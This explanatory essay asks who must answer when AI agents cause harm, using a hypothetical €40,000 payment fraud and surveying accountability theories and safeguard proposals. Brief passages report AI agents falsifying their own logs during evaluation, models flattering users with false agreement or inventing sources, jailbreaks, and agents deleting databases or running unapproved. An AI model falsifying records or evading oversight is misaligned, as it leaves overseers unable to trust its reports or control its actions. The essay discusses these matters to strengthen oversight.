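# Joint human and AI accountability: can minimum conditions be specified?

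## What it means for a person and an AI system both to be answerable

Joint human and AI accountability is the idea that when a person and an AI system act together and harm follows, both should have to answer for it. This has become a practical issue because companies now give whole tasks to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little direction, using tools such as email, databases and payment software. A person usually still sets the task or approves the result, but often cannot say why the agent did what it did. Nobody has settled whether the agent's own explanation counts as an answer.

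In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to prepare 200 outgoing payments a day. A clerk has four hours to approve them, or 72 seconds each. One morning, a forged email in a regular supplier's name announces a new bank account. The agent changes the supplier's record and prepares the next payment, the clerk approves it, and €40,000 goes to the fraudster's account. A phone call to the supplier would have exposed the fraud, but a ten-minute call takes up the time available for eight other payments.

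The clerk, her manager, the company and the firm that built the agent might all owe someone an explanation. Some writers would add the agent. Deciding who does owe one is hard without knowing what owing an explanation involves.

### Actor, forum and consequence

The usual starting point for defining accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted to assess whether European Union bodies were accountable, but found that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He therefore defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, who can be an individual or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever has the right to demand the account, such as a court, a regulator,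 a manager, an auditor or an injured person. Writers on AI still use this model. For example, *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the rationales that AI models give, takes its definition of accountability from Bovens.

The process has three stages. In the information stage, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something failed, why. In the discussion stage, the forum tests whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges, and a consequence may follow. In the payment case, the clerk reports what she saw on her screen, her manager asks why she didn't doubt a new account number, and the manager decides whether to warn her, retrain her or give her more time.

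For Bovens, accountability differs from merely passing on information because the actor "may" face consequences, whether or not the forum ever imposes any. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries can secure redress without the power to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward actors. The consequence can also come from outside the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

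This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. If the company publishes its agent's activity log, that is transparency, because no particular forum has to examine the log and nobody has to defend it. A spending limit on the agent is control, because it directs conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify anything. Consulting the staff before introducing the agent is participation.

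Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adapted the model to AI as a chain of seven states: someone delegates a task to an AI agent; a forum requests an explanation; it receives a response; discussion follows; the forum judges; it imposes a sanction; and someone updates the AI. Each transition between states has a probability, because the process can loop (an incomplete judgement sends the forum back for more data) or skip a state. The final update is Kun's main addition. He thinks reward and punishment are only tools for protecting people from the next harmful act.

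Two of Kun's examples show the chain working and failing. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates by algorithm. They checked, among other things, whether it correctly tested its models against a US guideline that no group's hiring rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The auditors requested information, received it, judged it and asked for more, and they gave the company 30 days to fix any faults before publication. Publication was the only sanction, and in Kun's reading the auditors skipped the discussion state. In the Houston school district, the chain failed much earlier. The district used a proprietary algorithm to rate teachers and based dismissals and pay rises on the ratings, but neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced them. The teachers won in court about a decade after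 the algorithm was introduced.

Kun's wording leaves some doubt about who must answer, and much of the later disagreement stems from that ambiguity. He objects that people cannot question or sanction much of today's AI, which treats the AI as the actor. But when he explains what accountable AI means, the forum questions a responsible party, such as the developer, about the AI.

### What the relation presupposes

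In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) name three "conditions of possibility" that must be met before anyone can be accountable.

The first condition is recognised authority. The principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, grants the agent authority to serve its interests, and the agent recognises that the forum will hold it to account for how it does so. Without this recognition, the agent's reporting would be voluntary. The second condition, interrogation, requires the actor to be open to outside scrutiny, since being accountable only to oneself amounts to not being accountable. The last condition is a limit on power, which means that the forum's monitoring and evaluation must constrain what the actor can do with the task it has received.

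The clerk meets all three easily. She accepts that her manager may question her, and the manager can both question her and take away her right to approve payments. The company can type questions to the agent, read its replies, and cut off its access to the payment software. Recognition is harder for the agent, because philosophers disagree about whether a system can recognise a forum's authority or fill the actor's role at all.

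Novelli and colleagues also break the relation into seven features: context, range, agent, forum, standard, process and implications. In their loan example, the agent is a bank that uses AI. The bank answers to a customer for the algorithm that rates creditworthiness, because of discriminatory data. It does so by explaining itself on request, and it may have to revise the result.

Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, whereas Novelli and colleagues think an arrangement that lacks enforcement can survive as a surrogate, as happens between states, where no central government exists to punish anyone. The difference matters here because a system can produce an explanation far more easily than it can suffer a penalty. Kun's stricter view seems right, at least for the payment case. A company has only been candid if it explains in full how it lost the money but nobody can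 then make it pay the supplier.

### Answering, causing, deserving blame, being liable

Answerability, one part of accountability, means being open to a demand for reasons and owing a reply. It is easy to confuse with related ideas, including blame and causal involvement. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on the philosophy of criminal law, separates them using the example of a damaged car. You come home to find your car smashed, and I tell you that I drove into it. You would not blame me at once, but you would expect me to explain, and you could criticise me for walking off with a shrug. I might say that I swerved to avoid a small boy, or a snail. Either explanation, if true, would answer you, but you could still blame me if it was a snail. If an unforeseeable fit had left me unconscious at the wheel, my body would have played a part in the collision, but I would have nothing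 to answer for as an agent.

So causing a harm does not by itself make someone answerable, and being answerable creates only a presumption of blame, which a good explanation can defeat. Legal liability is a separate question, because the law can set its own threshold. The same article mentions an English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, of which a person can be convicted without fault, even if they had no means of knowing they were committing it. Under the UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, by contrast, once the prosecution proves possession, the accused must explain, and can escape conviction by proving that he neither knew, suspected nor had reason to suspect what he was carrying. The article calls this strict answerability without strict liability, and argues that ordinary morality usually works the same way. For example, someone who knocks over a vase owes the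 owner an explanation even if a running child pushed him into it.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply that idea to AI agents. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent. She is still answerable for what it does, regardless of fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. On this view, the clerk's employer is answerable for the €40,000 even if nobody in the company deserves blame.

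With AI, answerability can also be confused with the ability to reply to users. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) distinguishes the two for judgements. Being answerable for a judgement means being able to give reasons for it and respond to objections. The paper adds that objections must be able to change the judgement, otherwise responding to them is only a formality. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports a similar distinction from earlier work on organisations, in which responsiveness means attention to the needs of the people an organisation serves, while answerability is the expectation that one will give an account on demand. An agent that apologises for the lost payment but later repeats the mistake is at most responsive.

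### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody may be left to answer goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what it will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This division fails for machines that learn while in use. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting that was costly to miss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own parameters after delivery, and errors are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of such acts, which fall into what he calls the responsibility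 gap, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic, so society must find a way to deal with the gap in morals and law.

Not everyone accepts that such gaps exist. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys the debate and describes the problem as a mismatch between how much responsibility people feel someone should bear and how much anyone can bear under the leading theories. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because no one reasonably expects someone to be responsible. Some philosophers say that apparent gaps close if we ask who can give reasons as well as who is to blame. Da Silva is cautious about this, and the payment case suggests why. The company may explain everything and still leave the supplier with nobody whom it is fair to blame. Someone may also accept the blame without knowing what the agent did.

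### Three positions on who answers

On the humans-only position, the human side owes the whole account of the system. The human side consists of the system's developer, its deployer (here the company) and the operator who directs or approves what it does. Baum and colleagues place answerability with the human principal. *No One to Blame* (2026) supports this position on the grounds that AI systems have no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions, and that users who credit them with agency shift accountability away from the people who really bear it. *Follow the Norm* also denies that AI systems are persons with moral standing, but notes that users increasingly treat them as accountable anyway.

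A two-sided arrangement requires both the human side and the system side to answer, and an answer from one does not release the other from its obligation. The arrangement is attractive because each side can supply something the other lacks. The agent may be the only source for why it altered the supplier's record, while the company has the money and the power to change the process. Kun's complaint that people cannot question or sanction AI points toward such an arrangement, though he does not work out how the two answers would fit together.

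On the substitution position, a system's answer can replace a human's, at least where no human had enough control. Matthias comes close to this position in *From coder to creator* (2009). He proposes five criteria for ascribing purely legal responsibility to machines, while trying to avoid the mind-body problem, and suggests that another author's notion of "quasi-responsibility" might also help with the responsibility gap.

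Suppose the agent gives a complete and accurate explanation of the lost payment, and the company withdraws the agent's access to the bank. On the humans-only view, the explanation is evidence, the withdrawal is a repair, and the company still has to answer for the loss. On the two-sided view, the agent may have done its part while the company has not. A defender of substitution could consider the matter closed, provided no person had enough control to be fairly held answerable.

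Other authors use the phrase "two sides" differently. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, subtitles the chapter "It Takes Two to Tango", where the two are the developer and the deployer. Constantino argues that the human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act bind both, and that imposing the duty on only one would defeat its purpose. Both parties are on the human side, so the argument is compatible with the view that only humans are answerable.

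### Who might answer for the €40,000

| Who might have to answer | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Her manager | Approving the payment; what she checked in 72 seconds |
| The manager | The board, an auditor | Allowing four hours for 200 approvals |
| The company, as deployer | The unpaid supplier, a regulator, a court | Giving an agent the power to change account details; making good the loss |
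| The developer | The company, a court | How the agent treats changed account numbers; what warnings came with it |
| The AI agent | The clerk, the manager, an auditor | Which records it relied on; why it raised no alarm |

Whether the last row belongs in the table is exactly what the three positions dispute.

Reading down the left-hand column of such a list, the supplier faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which several parties contributed and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each did. The company faces what he calls the problem of many eyes, since a regulator, an auditor and a supplier each judge it by different standards. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold the person at the top to account for everyone, pick any member to stand for the whole, or judge each person by his or her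 own contribution. He considers the individual route the fairest for assigning penalties. An AI agent complicates that route most, because it depends on separating the agent's contribution from the clerk's. The supplier mainly wants the money, so it will do better to pursue the company as a whole.

### What a list of minimum conditions would have to achieve

A minimum condition is a requirement without which accountability fails. Writers have proposed several lists of conditions for AI, and each list must pass three tests to count as a list of minimum conditions.

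Each condition must be necessary, so a critic can refute one by finding an arrangement that lacks it and still holds someone to account. Bovens himself uses ombudsmen as such a counterexample. They obtain redress without formal powers of punishment, so those powers cannot be a minimum condition, although the possibility of some consequence can be.

The conditions must also be sufficient together, so a critic can challenge them by finding a case that meets them all but in which accountability still fails. Bovens lists seven elements that make a relationship count as accountability, and treats the adequacy of the arrangement as a separate question. A manager who questions the clerk, hears her out and cuts her bonus therefore satisfies all seven elements, even though nobody has yet asked why the clerk had 72 seconds.

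Philosophers have tried to state equally tight conditions for a related idea, the responsibility gap. According to Da Silva, Himmelreich holds that such a gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would be responsible. The AI agent is plausibly a minimal agent, and a human bookkeeper who changed the account number because of one email would probably be responsible. The remaining question is whether no one is responsible, and the company's records cannot settle that without a theory of responsibility.

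The remaining test is that an outsider must be able to check whether each condition holds. Bovens rejected broad definitions of accountability largely because they made it hard to establish whether an official was subject to accountability. It is similarly hard to establish whether "the clerk had enough time." An auditor could verify in an afternoon that "the clerk had at least three minutes for any payment to a changed account, and the log records it." But two minutes might work just as well, in which case three minutes is not a necessary condition.

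## Arguments over whether an AI system can answer for anything

### Can an optimiser follow a norm?

The most ambitious case for leaving the payment agent off the list of those who must answer starts from how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a language model's outputs, a second model learns to turn those preferences into a single score, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that score well. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims to prove that no system built this way can bear any accountability, however capable it becomes. The argument has four premises:

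1. Only a system that norms can govern is able to bear accountability. It isn't enough that others can judge its output against a norm.
2. Norms govern a system only if it refuses to trade certain boundaries for anything else, and has an alarm that halts it at such a boundary without first calculating whether halting pays.
3. A system whose every step maximises a score has neither, because it converts all values into one number and always moves on to the best-scoring output.
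4. Language models trained on human feedback are systems of that kind.

Sarma concludes that the whole of the accountability stays with designers, deployers and operators.

A system trades a boundary when, for example, it values factual accuracy at 100 points and sacrifices it whenever doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. The alarm has to work without reasoning, as pain does when someone touches a hot stove, because a faulty system cannot reliably diagnose its own fault. A second monitor to check the first would need a third to check it.

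Humans make such trades too. The clerk in the payment case skipped the phone call to keep the other payments moving. Sarma answers this kind of objection by saying that a human could have stopped, so the human's failure breaches a norm, whereas the system's failure is mathematically necessary.

The reply works only if language models are maximisers through and through, which is doubtful. Scores shaped the model during training, but a deployed model normally generates text without using the scoring model. It runs fixed weights that yield probabilities for the next word. Sarma relies on a very similar distinction to defend humans. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but the creatures it produced carry out their adaptations and don't calculate fitness from moment to moment. Anyone who exempts people on this ground has to show why it doesn't also exempt a trained network. Sarma points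 out that models agree with users' false statements, invent sources, and can be led by prompts known as "jailbreaks" to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. These are good reasons to distrust a model's boundaries, but they don't show that it has none, just as one official taking a bribe doesn't show that officials have no scruples.

An AI agent is also usually more than a language model. The company could surround the model with software that freezes any payment to a changed account until someone records a phone call. Sarma classes such a filter as outside management of an instrument, but leaves open whether a component that doesn't optimise could serve as the alarm in a hybrid system. Sarma also concedes that outside observation can show that the alarm is missing but can never prove that it is present, even in a human. An auditor therefore couldn't certify that the clerk has the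 alarm either, so it is no use as a minimum condition.

Even if the proof were sound, it would leave the agent one role, like that of a recording in court. Sarma contrasts a recording with a witness. Courts find recordings useful, and a recording may give the same true sentence as a witness about where the defendant was, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth.

Sarma predicts that professionals who verify AI output against a quota will end up checking only whether it has the expected surface features. Accountability would then be impossible, on this account, because the only parties able to bear it would no longer really be verifying anything. A clerk with 72 seconds per payment is close to that point. The argument therefore supports the humans-only position only where the humans have the time and standing to say no.

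### Nothing to lose

A simpler argument applies regardless of how the system was trained. Accountability requires that the actor may face consequences. Consequences matter only to a being that can mind them, and as far as anyone knows, an AI system doesn't mind anything. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* makes this argument in terms of consciousness, claiming that praise, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

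*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) reports that the philosopher Christian List suggests AI systems might be fit to bear responsibility in the way that organisations are. Companies feel nothing either, and courts fine them, but those fines affect people. A fine takes money from the owners and may lead to a director losing her job. The payment agent owns nothing, and if the company cuts off its access to the bank, only the company notices a loss.

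Kun's view that sanctions exist to prevent the next harmful act suggests a different reply. Cutting off the agent's access does that, whether or not the agent minds. But replacing a car's worn brakes also prevents harm, and nobody thinks that holds the car to account. A defender of the agent's place on the list therefore needs a way to tell a sanction from a repair. The best test is probably whether the measure follows from a forum's judgement of the actor's own explanation. By that test, withdrawing access after questioning the agent and judging its explanation would be a sanction, while withdrawing it as a precaution would not, although the agent would lose the same access in both cases.

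For today's systems, the argument seems right about consequences. But it doesn't affect whether a system can tell a forum what it did or respond to questions, because neither requires anyone to suffer.

### Cover for the company

Some critics are concerned with who gains from calling AI systems autonomous, more than with what the systems are. They argue that when people think a machine made a decision, they are less likely to scrutinize those who chose its data, designed it and deployed it. Companies have an interest in encouraging this. Treating the system as answerable would therefore reduce accountability overall, even if the philosophical case for doing so were sound.

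Organisations can blame their AI systems for harm. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a legal system unprepared for agents that already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents. A hospital whose clinical tool recommends a harmful treatment can say that the algorithm made the decision, and the patient may find it hard to identify anyone else to hold responsible.

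This is a serious objection to the substitution position, which holds that a system's answer can replace a human's. It has less force against a two-sided arrangement, because the agent's answer doesn't release the company from giving its own. A critic can fairly respond that, despite this rule, people may blame the company less once they have a machine to blame, and only experiments can settle that. But failing to question the agent can also protect the company. If the agent's records are the only evidence of why the supplier's account number changed, and nobody examines them, the company can say that nobody knows why.

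### Accountable without being blameworthy

Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be accountable even though nobody can blame it. They first choose a "level of abstraction", the set of observable features an observer uses to describe the agent. The observer then sets a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil to the extent that they violate it. Neither judgement depends on free will or mental states, so a system without them can still be a source of moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders treat responsibility, which does involve mental states, as a separate matter.

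In the payment case, the threshold might be that no money goes to a changed account before someone has phoned the supplier. The agent crossed that threshold, and a judge can say so without asking what the agent believed. Auditors could already use this method to assess conduct.

However, this approach uses "accountable" in a weaker sense than Bovens does. The agent counts as accountable because its act fell below a standard, but it doesn't owe anyone an explanation and no forum need question it. Coeckelbergh has objected that the approach lowers the requirements for moral agency. He wanted to bring artificial agents into moral discussion while keeping the intuition that humans have a special relation to morality.

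Gogoshin later went further than Floridi and Sanders, holding that a capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms is enough for responsible agency. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) reject this in *Find the Gap*, arguing that people hold one another responsible in order to form better agents, which takes more than producing better behaviour. Engineers can improve a system's behaviour, but only the engineers understand why it is better. Similarly, an asteroid does not become a responsible agent because someone steers it away from Earth.

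### Answering as something one party does for another

Answering for an act may not require moral agency, which an AI system may lack. On relational accounts, answering is a practice between someone who acts and someone affected by the act, and its success depends on whether the affected person gets what she is entitled to ask for, such as an explanation she can use. This seems to imply that the inner life of the party that replies is irrelevant, and that an AI system could take part.

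Coeckelbergh is the best-known defender of a relational account, but in his version a person still does the answering. Vallor and Vierkant describe its aim as making humans more answerable to other humans for what their systems do. The system's explanations help the person to answer.

Tigard comes closer to treating the system itself as answerable, though even he accepts that machines cannot answer for themselves as moral agents. He proposes that systems should give explanations, reasons or justifications that help people understand why things happen to them. He also points out that people already deal sensibly with harm done by things that cannot be responsible, such as dogs that bite, and can demand that a system do better in future.

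*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* brings out a gap in the relational argument too. Statements and promises create commitments to the person who hears them. If the agent tells the clerk that it has checked the new account number, she is entitled to rely on that, and someone has to stand behind it. The paper argues that the usual suggestion, treating a chatbot as a proxy for somebody else, doesn't solve the problem. The agent's answers are also statements of this kind, so the more questions it answers, the more commitments somebody must honour. At a minimum, an arrangement that lets the agent answer ought to name who stands behind what it says.

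### Vulnerability instead of knowledge and control

Matthias traced the responsibility gap to a lack of knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant call this a red herring, because humans lack both as well. Psychologists report that hunger, fatigue and cues people don't notice affect their decisions, and that people often make up reasons afterwards without realising it. Researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate, as Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge, but the argument doesn't depend on the more striking ones. A clinician may have no idea why she missed a diagnosis, yet she and her patient both know that she is the one who must answer for it.

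Some philosophers treat responsible agency as a skill that needs constant practice, like mountain biking, rather than as a fixed trait. People maintain this skill by reacting to one another. A patient's sense of betrayal may make the clinician more careful next time, even if she could not have foreseen the harm. This works only because the reaction can affect the clinician, whose reputation, income and professional standing are at stake, as the patient's health is.

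Vallor and Vierkant then change the case. The patient uploads her test results, and an AI system returns a wrong diagnosis that leaves her permanently disabled. The medical professional only samples the system's results from time to time, as one of a team of engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient. She did not trust any of them as she trusted the clinician in the earlier case, and none has an obvious duty to face her. Vallor and Vierkant call this absence the vulnerability gap. In a further variation, a single medic invented and built the system, and only she deployed it. The medic may understand the error no better than the team does, but she clearly must answer for it.

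The comparison is imperfect because the inventor alone decided to build the system and use it on patients, a kind of control that no member of the team had. Someone who thinks control is what matters can therefore explain the difference between the cases just as well.

Their airline example is more convincing, because it shows that someone can be exposed to anger without being able to do anything about its cause. A stranded passenger confronts a desk agent, who sees the same information on the screen as he does but has no one to call and no power to rebook him. His anger can hurt her but cannot improve anything, and both of them know it. Vallor and Vierkant count this as a moral injury to her, since the job denies her the chance to act well when the situation demands it.

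Vallor and Vierkant don't rule out a system side in a two-sided arrangement, since they are open to the machine parts of a system giving "more limited answers". But they think the injured person lacks someone they can reach, and the payment agent can't fill that role. An agent that replied patiently to every complaint might even hide the fact that no person was listening. The human side must therefore include at least one person who is open to the supplier's complaint and able to change how the company pays its bills. The clerk is exposed but can't change much, so her manager, who set the time limit, is a better candidate.

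How much this matters depends on the harm. The company can pay the supplier without anyone feeling remorse, but the disabled patient may also want someone to face her, which a fine can't provide.

### Taking answerability by an act of will

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that some responsibility gaps are real. He argues that a person can also close one simply by declaring herself responsible, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it. In his view, she can do this before or after the harm, but the only kind of responsibility she can take on this way is answerability.

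He reaches this restriction by rejecting a proposal from Champagne and Tonkens, who wanted military commanders to accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons might do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so a commander's promise to accept it makes no difference. Blaming her is inappropriate if she did nothing wrong, and she deserves blame anyway if she did. Answerability avoids this problem because a person can owe an explanation without being at fault.

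Suppose the company's finance director writes to the supplier and says that she will answer for the lost payment. On Kiener's view, she now owes the supplier an answer that she might not otherwise have owed. But her declaration doesn't make her a proper target for punishment, and Kiener allows that its effect may be limited. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, agrees with him that only particular people can take responsibility for a given outcome, so the same letter from a stranger would change nothing. Vallor and Vierkant object that Kiener's proposal doesn't fully explain why it matters who ends up responsible. The proposal also has a practical weakness, because the supplier gets nothing if no one chooses to take responsibility.

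Kiener later came to think that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. His example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The child's parents can demand that he explain how he was driving and acknowledge his part in what happened, and it would be callous of him to dismiss it as misfortune. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, *AI and Responsibility* finds too many candidates for that role: software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Kiener therefore worries about how to deal with so many answerable people at once, rather than about a gap. Kiener (2025) presents a single theory that combines this strict answerability with the power to take responsibility. If he is right that so many people must answer anyway, voluntarily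 taking responsibility is probably most useful for deciding which of them speaks to the victim first.

However, Kiener's definition leaves little room for the system to answer for anything. He defines answering for an act as giving the reasons that seemed to justify it, which is different from reporting its causes. An eyewitness who gives a detached report of an accident isn't answering for it. The payment agent's log is at best a report of that kind. The agent can also print a justification, but the printed reasons may have had nothing to do with the payment.

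### An old problem under a new name

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, denies that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap. Llorca Albareda argues that if an AI system is a moral agent with responsibility, it should be understood as part of a responsible collective, and the question becomes how groups can be responsible. If it is a moral agent without responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders hold, or not a moral agent at all, the remaining problem is the problem of many hands that Bovens described. Llorca Albareda grants that AI brings new things to be responsible for, namely huge databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

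If a sole trader builds and runs her own payment agent, she shares that work with no one, so the reduction implies that no gap can arise. Vallor and Vierkant's example of the inventor-medic suggests that the reduction is right about who must answer. It may still be wrong about blame, since Matthias would say that the trader could not have predicted what a learning system would do.

Da Silva treats the two problems as connected but distinct, and illustrates the difference with a case in which several people build an AI diagnostic tool in a garage. Each contributes, but even together they aren't responsible enough to account for all the harm it does, and they are too loosely organised to count as a group agent. Sorting out many hands would not help here, because an investigator who worked out everyone's exact share would still find the total too small.

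Even so, the reduction is a useful warning to anyone designing a two-sided arrangement. It implies that either the people around the agent answer for their own contributions or they and the agent answer together as one body, so the agent never gives a second, independent answer.

### Which stages a system could undergo

Unlike Bovens, most of these writers don't divide accountability into information, discussion and consequence. Extending their views to his three stages gives roughly the following result for the payment agent.

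| View | Informing the forum | Discussing its conduct | Facing judgement and a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarma | Yes, as a recording does | No, because norms cannot govern it | No; everything falls on humans |
| Consequences require feeling | Yes | Possibly | It can be judged, but no penalty means anything to it |
| Autonomy as cover for companies | Yes, if humans must still explain | Yes, on the same condition | Only alongside a consequence for the company |
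| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, but their account doesn't require it | Not required | Judgement without blame |
| Tigard | Yes | It can give reasons, though not as a moral agent | People can demand that it do better |
| Vallor and Vierkant | Limited answers | No, if discussion means a moral exchange | Correction, but nothing it can feel |
| Kiener | Yes, as an eyewitness does | Doubtful, since it must offer justifying reasons | No; a human has to answer |
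| Llorca Albareda | Yes | Only as part of a responsible collective | Only as part of a responsible collective |

Even the views most opposed to calling the agent answerable allow it to provide information. None of the views gives the agent a penalty that would matter to it, so any consequence must either be a correction or fall on people.

The main disagreement is about discussion. The clerk can point out that the email announcing the new account came from an unfamiliar address, and the agent may then withdraw its claim that the change looked routine. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* requires that objections be able to change a judgement, and this exchange meets that requirement while it lasts. But the agent may treat the next forged email the same way as the first unless it stores the correction or someone at the company changes its instructions.

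## The conditions that have been proposed

If an agent withdraws a mistake when questioned and then repeats it, its answer has had no effect. Several writers have tried to prevent this by listing what people and systems must each supply when they work together. Five proposals from 2026 are specific enough to apply to the case of the lost €40,000. All five are supported by argument but not by tests, so the best available check is to try them on a case.

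### What the machine supplies and what people supply

Jovanović (2026), in *The Protocol of Shared Answerability*, comes closest in name to a two-sided arrangement. The paper is an independent author's preprint and has not gone through peer review. Jovanović's complaint is that machines increasingly recommend, rank and carry out decisions, while only humans bear the cost when these go wrong. The remedy has five elements, which in the payment case might look like this:

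- Verifiable execution: someone can confirm, without taking the agent's word for it, that it changed the supplier's record.
- Bounded delegation: the agent may prepare payments but has no access to anything else.
- Human authorisation of high-impact acts: a person approves the new account number.
- Refusal structures: the agent or the clerk can decline to go ahead.
- "Reality-binding review": someone finds out whether the supplier got its money, and changes the process if it did not.

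Jovanović has the machine spot patterns and anomalies and leave a trail that people can review. Humans authorise, keep final accountability and provide "somatic witness", which seems to mean that they feel the consequences. The system never bears a consequence itself and supplies material that people use to give an account, so the protocol is closer to the humans-only position than the word "shared" in its title suggests.

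A companion preprint by the same author, *Shared Answerability as a Condition of AI Safety* (Jovanović, 2026), states the last element more clearly. It requires that neither the system nor the institution using it can pass on the consequences of an error without revising anything. A company that left the supplier unpaid and did not change its process would fail that requirement.

### Limits that software can enforce

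Bounded delegation is the easiest element to make precise, because engineers who build payment tools for agents have had to do so already. *Mandato* (2026) describes a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do. Its scope is a finite set of grants, each of the form g = (τ, Π, κ, q). Here τ names a tool, Π restricts the inputs the agent may give it, and q caps the rate or the total. The remaining term, κ, takes one of three values: "auto" lets the action run, "confirm" makes it wait for a person, and "forbid" blocks it but leaves the attempt visible in the log. The company could write three grants for its payment agent:

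- Prepare a payment: auto, provided the account matches the one on file, up to a daily total.
- Change a supplier's account: confirm.
- Approve a payment: forbid.

The clerk would then have had to consider the new account number separately, instead of seeing it as one detail in a payment that looked normal.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar mandate, which also has an expiry date and states whether the agent may delegate to other agents. When an action needs fresh approval, the approver's signature for that specific action accompanies it.

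Such signatures establish who approved what, but not whether the approver had good grounds. *ActWithin* (2026) describes AP2, a protocol for purchases by AI agents, in which a payment mandate fixes the payee, the amount and the means of payment. A person who is present consents to those exact terms, while someone who is absent approves constraints in advance, and the agent later presents those constraints together with the terms it has signed itself. If the clerk had signed a similar mandate for the €40,000, every signature would have been valid, but the money would still have gone to the fraudster, because the account she approved was his.

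Deciding which acts are high-impact takes more than setting a threshold amount. In a worked example in *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without asking anyone. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor requires evidence that the payee and the destination account are correct, approval from the person who delegated the task, and a second approver because the amount exceeds $25,000. The fraudulent payment was large enough to require a second approver, but an approver with 72 seconds might also have missed the forgery. Evidence about the destination account would have exposed it. The company should therefore treat any change of account as high-impact, even on a €300 invoice.

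Refusal can also be precise. In a test case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if it is within his limit. The first policy file the assistant would open gives the limit as 100,000, but a later notice cut it to 50,000 four days before the request. The correct response is to register the payment, decline to approve it and say that it must go to the finance manager. An auditor can check from the log whether the assistant did this. The case also shows that a useful refusal requires an up-to-date rule and someone the assistant can refer the matter to.

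### A register of agents

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the laboratories that build the most advanced AI, but it proposes a register of agents that any company could keep. It describes an agent as a one-time instruction that is stored without its purpose and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved to another job. Each agent should therefore have a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Another system must record what the agent does, because an agent can falsify its own log, as agents under evaluation at OpenAI did in 2026.

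Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey, commissioned by a seller of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running in their systems but only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. They advise treating these figures as rough. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in companies keeping such records.

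How much the register would have helped depends on how the owner worded the purpose. "Pay our suppliers" could include changing an account number. If the owner had instead written "Pay approved invoices to the accounts on file", they would have had to remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records.

The same paper sets a standard for answers to questions about control. An answer must give a person's name, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested, or else admit that nobody has. A statement such as "We take payment security seriously" would not count. A complete but unflattering answer from the company might be that a named manager has owned the agent since 1 March, that clerks challenged 14 of last month's 4,000 payments and changed nine, and that nobody has yet tried to stop the agent.

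### Instructions that include their reasons

Baum and colleagues want the principal to write down a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a human. The agent must be able to represent this agenda as reasons, which can outweigh one another and have exceptions. A closed list of rules doesn't meet this requirement, even if the agent happens to act correctly in every case.

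The forged email shows why reasons might matter. Suppose the company had told the agent to phone the supplier before changing an account, and the email also gave a new phone number. An agent that knew only the rule could call that number, hear the fraudster confirm the change, and still have followed the instruction. An agent that could use the reason for the rule, that anyone can fake an email, would call the old number.

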